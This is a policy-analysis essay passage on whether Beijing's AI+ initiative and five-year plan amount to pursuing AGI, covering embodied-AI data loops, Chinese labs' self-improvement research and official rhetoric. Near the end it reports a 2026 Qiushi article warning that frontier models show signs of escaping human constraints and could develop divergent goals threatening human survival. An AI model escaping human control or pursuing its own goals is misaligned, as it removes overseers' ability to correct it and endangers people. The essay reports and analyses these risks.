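Matthew Johnson made a much bolder case in October 2025, in the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*. He argues that China's AI strategy rests on two "inseparable pillars", breakthroughs in general models and the wide use of AI across the economy, so Beijing never had to choose between them. In his account, wide use makes money and strengthens the Party's claim to rule. Breakthroughs give China technology that foreigners can't cut off, and might lead to an AGI under Chinese control.

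Johnson's best evidence of the leadership's views is what Xi said at two Politburo study sessions on AI. In 2018 Xi urged scientists to venture into the "uncharted zones" of AI and called for disruptive breakthroughs in its theory and methods. The AI+ opinion's line about young researchers entering "uncharted territories" seems to echo the 2018 phrase. In April 2025 Xi again asked for advances in basic theory, and also for AI that upgrades industry. So Xi's interest in fundamental research predates the AI+ initiative and is hard to dismiss as the work of a junior drafter.

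Johnson infers more from these speeches than they can support. He writes that the 2018 speech "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used". If officials reveal a belief in AGI whether or not they mention it, no document could count against the theory.

In May 2023 Beijing's city government issued measures to promote general AI, which included "exploring new paths toward AGI" through robots and brain-inspired systems. The Chinese phrase, 探索通用人工智能新路径, is almost the same as the one national planners put into the five-year plan three years later. The planners may have borrowed the city's wording, which would make the line look less like a fresh decision by the leadership.

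Other places used the term more loosely. In December 2023 the city of Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, a centre for data storage, hosted a "General Artificial Intelligence Innovation Application Competition" that drew more than 120 companies. Days later, Anhui province co-hosted a similar national contest with over 300 teams, and some winners could get subsidies if they set up their projects locally. Johnson counts both contests as steps towards AGI. But AGI did not exist, so companies could not have entered applications of it. The officials must have meant general-purpose AI, probably the large models that had become popular that year. This supports Costigan's translation of the term more than Johnson's.

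### Do agents or large models amount to AGI?

Johnson's boldest claim is that the State Council, in the AI+ opinion, "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark". The opinion never mentions AGI, so the claim depends on whether what it does mention amounts to AGI.

| Wording in the AI+ opinion | How Johnson reads it | Something that would fit the wording without AGI |
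|---|---|---|
| New-generation smart devices and agents | Frontier models are central to changing the economy | An AI phone, or an agent that books freight |
| Large models for science | Part of building "AGI-adjacent" capabilities into every sector | A model that only forecasts the weather |
| AI-native enterprises | Firms with "operating logics rooted in general intelligence" | An insurer designed around today's AI |
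| Human–machine symbiosis in governance | Agents extend into administration and security | Faster paperwork |

The third row contains a mistake. The State Council wrote that such firms are based on AI. Johnson changed this to "general intelligence", and the argument depends on the word "general".

Agents don't amount to AGI either, because a system can be an agent in the full sense and still do only one kind of work. The agent that helps diagnose sick cows at Mengniu, for example, would be useless in a law firm. "Large" also doesn't mean "general", because it describes a model's size, not the breadth of its abilities.

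A better argument for Johnson would be that the first AGI will probably be an agent built on a very large model, so a country that gets good at both agents and large models is moving towards AGI. That's true, but it doesn't show that the country's government is pursuing AGI. The government could want agents as a step towards AGI, or because they can do routine work such as processing customs forms.

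The dates also make it hard to read the benchmark as AGI. On that reading, the State Council ordered most people or firms to use AGI by 2027, about two years after the opinion came out, and was willing to count AI phones towards the target.

Johnson predicted more prescriptive targets for computing power, model capability and the deployment of agents. The industry ministry set a target for industrial agents in January 2026, but the five-year plan contains no target for model capability, the part of the prediction that matters most for AGI.

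Johnson deserves some credit for arguing, five months before the plan mentioned general AI, that it was becoming an explicit national goal. But the plan's order to "explore" paths to general AI is well short of a benchmark, and Johnson was describing what he thought had already happened. He is right on the more modest point that Beijing funds both research and diffusion, and that officials see no conflict between them. The documents don't show that the leaders expect the research to produce AGI, or by when.

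### How deployment could lead to general AI

Zilan Qian, of the Oxford China Policy Lab, makes a version of this case that doesn't require China's leaders to believe in AGI. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" and thinks the ambition to build AGI comes mostly from scientists and company founders, whose ideas are slowly reaching the leaders. Many of these scientists and founders also have a different idea of how AI will become general.

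The dominant theory in leading American laboratories is recursive self-improvement, in which AI gets good enough at coding and research to build its successor, which then builds a better one. Although that loop can run entirely inside data centres, many Chinese researchers expect the important loop to involve AI acting in the physical world. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the Chinese developer Z.ai, describes first building a brain that can handle language and images, then giving it "hands and feet", and then letting it learn from the results of its actions.

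A robot that moves boxes in a warehouse shows how this would work. Its developers train a model on images and other data as well as text, because people have written very little about how a wet box feels when it starts to slip. They add a world model, which predicts how the robot's actions will change its surroundings. The world model searches through possible states of the warehouse, where a reasoning chatbot would search through steps in language. Suppose the robot predicts that it can lift a box, tries, and drops it. The developers use the difference between the prediction and the result to retrain the model, then send the new version to every robot they have sold. The robots now drop fewer boxes, so more warehouses buy them, which produces more data.

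Deployment matters in this theory because of the amount and variety of experience it provides. Suppose a laboratory runs 100 robots for 2,000 hours a year each. It collects 200,000 hours of experience. If a company has 50,000 robots in factories working the same hours, it collects 100 million, or 500 times as much, and they meet faulty lighting, odd packaging and careless colleagues that no laboratory would have thought to include. (These numbers are invented.)

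In Qian's account, Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, thinks AI can't improve itself indefinitely on a fixed set of data, because that data contains only what people have already expressed. As AI spreads through the physical world, it could gather new data, improve its own training and upgrade its own design, until it surpassed what it had learned from people. If Wu is right, a country that puts AI into most of its factories is also collecting the data needed for AGI. The AI+ initiative would then be an AGI policy in effect, even if no official at the NDRC thought of it as one.

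The theory deserves some suspicion because it suits China's circumstances so well. China has many factories and too few advanced chips, so its laboratories have an incentive to believe that something other than computing power is decisive. Qian acknowledges this and thinks that constraint, government priorities and real conviction probably developed together. American laboratories have the opposite incentive because they have plenty of chips and programmers, and they tend to believe that computing power and programming matter most.

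Chinese local governments have paid for robot "boot camps", where hundreds of robots practise everyday tasks, some with people guiding them remotely. Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, has released a free "universal brain" for robots and describes it as a step towards AGI. According to Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), China leads in physical AI, while the United States leads in software and in larger, more sophisticated agents.

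But Chinese researchers don't agree on this route. DeepSeek has shown no clear interest in robots. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award in computer science, considers robots crucial for AI to understand the physical world but still expects large models to be the foundation. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who has worked on embodied AI since the 1980s, puts learning from the physical world last of three stages, after learning from talking to people and from acting in virtual worlds. By his account, most of today's factory robots would contribute to a stage that AI hasn't properly reached.

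### What the loop needs

Officials also like the idea that AI improves with use. In the Party periodical *Hongqi Wengao*, Yang Jianlei (2026) describes China's millions of manufacturers as a testing ground where AI gets "smarter the more it is used". Yang hopes this will free China from the Western habit of adding ever more chips and electricity. The five-year plan likewise calls for valuable applications to drive improvements in models.

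But Yang writes that AI's ultimate role is as a new kind of "production tool", and that people don't really want it to be another independent "mind". Yang therefore doesn't think the loop ends in AGI as most American researchers imagine it. The official version of the loop starts with the same steps as Wu's but leads to better industrial technology, so a government document that mentions applications improving models is not making a coded reference to AGI.

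The loop could lead further only if the data gets back to the people who train the models, and Chinese hospitals and factories often have little reason to share it.

The lessons also have to carry over from one job to another, which is the harder condition. Nanjing Steel's sensors have made its AI very good at predicting the temperature of a blast furnace, but it isn't obvious that a million more readings would help the same system comfort a patient or write a contract. If skills don't transfer, China could end up with thousands of excellent specialised systems and no general one. If they do, as they did to a surprising extent when developers trained language models on very different kinds of text, every factory's data would help build a general system. Nobody has yet shown whether skills transfer this way for physical work on a large scale.

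Some Chinese scholars doubt that today's models can acquire practical skill. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports Jiang Yuhao's argument that generative AI remains limited to explicit and repetitive work. Jiang bases this on Polanyi's paradox, the observation that people know more than they can put into words. Supporters of the physical route would accept the problem and offer their loop as the solution, since a robot can learn from a cleaner's movements without the cleaner explaining them. But this is a hope about future systems, so it doesn't refute Jiang's point about current ones.

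The loop is also slow. A program can test thousands of changes to itself in a day, but a robot has to be built and then has to handle real objects. Leaders who believed in this route might therefore expect AGI and still write ordinary growth figures for 2030. This is probably the best way to reconcile the combined reading with the plan's numbers, but it only works if the leaders don't expect AGI soon.

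### Self-improvement under an AI+ label

Chinese laboratories are also pursuing an approach close to the American one. In September 2025, the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, published research on a system that records how AI agents use software tools on real tasks and feeds the records directly back into training. The institute called this a "self-evolving closed loop". The system also produced more than 100 new neural network designs in two days, without people guiding the search.

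MiniMax, an AI developer listed in Hong Kong, reported in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of the new code its staff added to the company's software. Other Chinese developers see MiniMax as a purely commercial company with no particular interest in AGI.

Qian thinks the institute and MiniMax are both attempting recursive self-improvement by most technical readings, though neither used the term. The institute presented its work as a way to make AI more active and to help meet the state's AI+ adoption targets. MiniMax said only that it was getting close to "infinite agent scaling".

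The examples are suggestive, but neither shows that AI is speeding up its own improvement. A company can have AI write most of its code while people still decide what to build and which experiments to run. Researchers have long used computers to search for network designs automatically, so 100 new designs are valuable only if some of them beat the old ones by enough to matter. The examples do show that officials could classify research on self-improving AI under AI+, alongside farm drones and hospital assistants, which weakens any argument that treats everything under AI+ as applied work.

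The institute published within weeks of the AI+ opinion, so its researchers had almost certainly begun the work before the State Council set its targets. Like Nanjing Steel, they were probably giving existing work a label their superiors would recognise. Qian doesn't see this as concealment. Automating code is useful whatever a company believes about AGI, and a state laboratory that wants support has good reason to use the state's terms.

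If researchers have to present AGI work as AI+ work, they must think that the people above them care more about AI+. They wouldn't need to do this if the leadership had made AGI a top priority. The laboratories' behaviour is good evidence that China is pursuing diffusion and general AI together, but it suggests that the leadership directs diffusion and mostly tolerates work on general AI.

Chinese developers have since become more open about self-improvement. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The contrast between Chinese robots and American software is less sharp than when Qian wrote, because the same company now talks about both.

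### Transformation without a threshold

China's leaders may not think in terms of AGI, although whether they expect it is the central question in both readings. The leaders could expect AI to transform society through wide use over many years, without attaching much importance to the moment a system matches people at everything.

Suppose office work consists of 100 tasks, and AI can do 20 of them today, 50 in 2030 and 80 in 2035. By a strict definition, there would still be no AGI in 2035, because people would be better at the last 20. But schools would be teaching different things, most offices would have reorganised, and many occupations would have disappeared. A planner who expected this could sincerely write about "revolutionary leaps" without mentioning AGI.

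Yang's article fits this position better than the other two. Yang calls AI a tool, but also writes that machines are changing from tools that carry out orders into agents that actively work with people. He expects workers to become "super individuals" who handle complex decisions while AI does the routine work. He wants people to stay at the centre of society, but doesn't see this as a reason to expect less change.

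Noema's *After The AI Revolution* describes AI that could spot language delays in rural children earlier and help small farmers predict the weather. It predicts that AI will improve the lives of China's rural poor by connecting them to systems that already shape city life, rather than through "a single breakthrough". The change could be enormous for a villager even if the technology is ordinary by the standards of a leading laboratory.

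A forthcoming paper by Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire of Harvard on China's "diffusion-forward" strategy argues that the American idea of an AI race has obscured what the United States and China are competing over, according to the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*. If they are competing to use AI most widely, a country could win without building AGI first.

A Chinese writer can also expect deep change from AI without welcoming all of it. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di wants as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. Rebecca Arcesati, who studies China's AI policy at the German research institute MERICS, writes in an introduction that Di is cautiously optimistic about China's AI industry but gloomier about the fate of socioeconomic systems.

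This position explains why the AI+ opinion mixes revolutionary phrases with modest orders. Supporters of the other two readings have more trouble explaining the mix. Those who favor the tool reading have to treat the revolutionary phrases as rhetoric, and those who favor the combined reading have to treat them as hints.

A weakness of this argument is that the last 20 tasks may matter more than the first 80. Wages could collapse once no essential work needs people, and AI would also be harder to supervise once it no longer depended on them. A government that ignored the threshold because it was vague could be badly surprised when AI crossed it.

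The third position is also hard to disprove. It predicts large changes spread over decades, and the official growth aims fit that, but they would equally fit a country that was only modernising its factories.

### Super intelligence as a diplomatic term

Evidence from outside the plans could help, because diplomats and contributors to Party journals write for different readers than the NDRC does. Several incidents in autumn 2026 at first seemed likely to settle the question.

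In mid-September, American AI executives were calling for the industry to slow down. Beijing rejected this, even though Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had just listed six main risks from AI in an essay (Rao, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, 2026). Columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote in The Straits Times that Beijing saw the American warnings of extinction as "fearmongering" and worried more about people using AI to tear society apart (*AI Armageddon looks different from China*, 2026).

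A government's refusal to slow AI development is weak evidence of whether it expects AGI soon. It would refuse if it was racing to build AGI, but also if it thought AGI was decades away and saw no reason to slow down.

Later that month Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI during a state visit. The White House said they had agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Stan (2026) went further, writing in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the two leaders had agreed to call AI super intelligence. If Xi had really agreed to that term, it would have been the strongest sign yet that he expected AI to surpass people.

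China's foreign ministry gave a cooler account. Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that a spokesperson, asked about the American wording, said China attached importance to the US position and respected its choice of term. The spokesperson kept saying "artificial intelligence". In the Chinese text of the reply, China respects the American 提法 (*tifa*), a word officials use for a set political phrase, which a government can respect without adopting.

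The term didn't mean much on the American side either. ChinaTechNews reports that on 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" and gave regulators 60 days to define the new term. It could then apply to software as ordinary as a spam filter. The talks show that both leaders thought AI important enough to discuss at length, but we can't tell from the term what Xi expects.

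### The *Qiushi* article

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Central Committee's theoretical journal, published an article on the global governance of AI that is much harder to explain away. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), credited to Qing Yuan, warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival.

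An intelligence explosion usually means a rapid rise in ability as AI improves itself. American laboratories talk about this software-driven future, which doesn't fit well with the slow route through robots. Qing also writes that advanced agents show signs of continuous self-evolution, and that existing tests can't predict the limits of their future abilities. The article never uses the term AGI, so a search for that term would miss the most dramatic passage about advanced AI in any of these official publications.

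The translation of Qing's phrase 智能爆发 (*zhineng baofa*) is open to some doubt. According to jacquesthibs, some Chinese readers take it more loosely as "intelligence burst", which could just mean a period of fast progress. The more literal Chinese word for "explosion" is 爆炸 (*baozha*). But the rest of Qing's sentence is about AI with its own goals endangering humanity, so the looser translation changes the meaning less than it might seem to.

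The larger dispute is over whose view this is. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan calls it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The outlet's editors would have known how foreigners and officials would read it. Others may see it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. Qing also doesn't call for AI development to slow down.

Much of Qing's article repeats a speech that Xi made at the World AI Conference in July 2026, including the demand that AI always remain under human control. Qing sometimes copies Xi's sentences without quotation marks, so other unmarked sentences may also be Xi's. But the warning about an intelligence explosion isn't among the remarks by Xi quoted in Qing's article or in two other official commentaries on the speech. *Qiushi* gives no job title for Qing, which could be a pen name of the kind that Party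 journals use for articles by a group.

If the leadership had adopted the warning as its new line, other official writers would probably repeat it. Zhang Hongshi (2026), who heads a provincial academy of social sciences, wrote about the risks of AI in *People's Daily* on 1 December. Zhang listed "system loss of control" among them and recommended close monitoring of high-risk systems with people ready to step in, but didn't mention an intelligence explosion or human survival. Two weeks is a short time for a phrase to spread, so this is only modest evidence that the earlier article was not an instruction.

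Still, official writing on AI's dangers had changed during the year. In July, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website had named biased algorithms, narrow news feeds and misuse of data, which are faults of ordinary products. Party media had already raised a more extreme danger in January, when *People's Daily* printed a conversation about superintelligence with the AI researcher Zeng Yi. But by the end of the year, official writers were themselves discussing loss of control, a risk that the AI+ opinion had not listed.

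There was also a diplomatic reason to publish the warning then. It came out three days before Xi met Trump again, at a summit in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed to "some joint guardrails" on AI. Qing argues that no country can manage these risks alone, and praises the World AI Cooperation Organization that China had set up in Shanghai. Emphasising a danger to all of humanity supports that argument, whether or not Qing expects the danger soon.

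The NDRC's message didn't change. On 3 November, before the *Qiushi* article, its official Wang Ruomeng was still promising to introduce AI one use at a time. In December the NDRC was still reporting how far AI had penetrated key industries. Nothing suggested that it had begun to plan for an intelligence explosion, though an economic ministry would be unlikely to do so without new orders.

Qing didn't ask for new orders of that kind. Qing wanted countries to begin cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as weather warnings and public health, and governments to leave industry room to experiment so that AI can bring its full value to the real economy. Qing came closer than any other official writer to predicting a machine that threatens humanity, but for the time being recommended much the same things as the AI+ opinion.
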